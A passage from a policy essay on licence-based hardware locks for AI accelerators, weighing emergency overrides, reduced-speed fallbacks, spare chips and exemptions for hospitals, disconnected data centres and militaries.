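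The review works because the hospital knows who the doctor is and can discipline or dismiss them. A chip can't detect whether the person invoking an emergency runs a hospital or has stolen the chip. The override would also have to work when the authority was unreachable, so the authority would have to grant the chip permission in advance. Someone who never intended to face a review could use a seven-day override to keep computing for another seven days. With weekly licenses and a seven-day reserve, the override would raise the longest enforcement delay from 14 days to 21.

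An override is still better than a license that lasts seven days longer, because lawful owners would rarely use it and each use would leave a record. The authority could ask why one hospital had declared six emergencies in a year. The records are useful only if the authority has staff to read them, and export enforcement is already understaffed.

One set of U.S. Air Force safety rules allowed a narrower kind of override. A commander could depart from a specific rule in an emergency but could not use a nuclear weapon before receiving and authenticating an order. A licensing authority could likewise waive a late inspection or a failed location check for a hospital while still requiring a signed license, so only the waived check would go unenforced. This would help if the authority was working but had a procedural reason to refuse, but not if the signing service was down.

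If chips without a valid license slowed down instead of stopping, the hospital would keep part of its computing without anyone's permission. If its 15 chips are normally fully busy processing 300 scans a day, they could process 60 at a fifth of their speed, which is enough if 40 are urgent. At the 1% in RAND's proposal, they could process three. The chips that enforcement is meant to stop would also keep running at the same reduced speed.

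The hospital could instead keep two spare accelerators of the same kind that need no license, which would cover the 40 urgent scans. Two chips pose no threat, but if each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States had two, the authority would give up control of 12,000, more than the 10,000 Petrie wants the lock to protect. Those chips would, however, be scattered over thousands of buildings. Ordinary processors would be safer where they can run the software, even slowly, because the proposals don't cover them and using them wouldn't weaken enforcement.

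For the hospital in the example, a seven-day reserve plus spare chips for urgent scans looks like the best trade-off. The reserve covers most outages, and the spare chips cover a long outage or a restart that erases the reserve. Both have to be in place before the licenses fail, because an exemption that officials grant during the crisis would arrive as a signed message through the system that had just broken down.

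### Military and disconnected sites

A submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, so the US Navy faced a problem similar to that of disconnected sites. A lock that needed a code from outside might have prevented a missile launch the president had ordered. For decades the Navy did without such locks, called PALs, and relied on procedures that involved much of the crew. It could accept this because nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea. According to the handbook, submarine crews now also need a code from outside to launch.

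There is a case for giving long licenses to a disconnected data center behind guards and fences, because new licenses are hard to deliver there and the chips are harder to steal than those in an ordinary warehouse. With a long license, chips can keep running for longer after the authority decides not to renew it, and the physical security partly makes up for that delay. It doesn't help if the authority distrusts the owner, because the guards work for the owner.

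A military exemption would weaken some schemes much more than others. A government running a national scheme against smuggling would lose little by exempting its own armed forces, and it would be unlikely to let a civilian office switch off their computers. In a treaty between rivals, however, each side may want to limit military computing most of all. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware mechanisms could help states verify agreements on the acceptable use of military AI. Such an agreement would bind mainly companies, universities and hospitals if every army's chips were exempt, but without any military exemption, each army would depend on a license that a rival might have the power to withhold.
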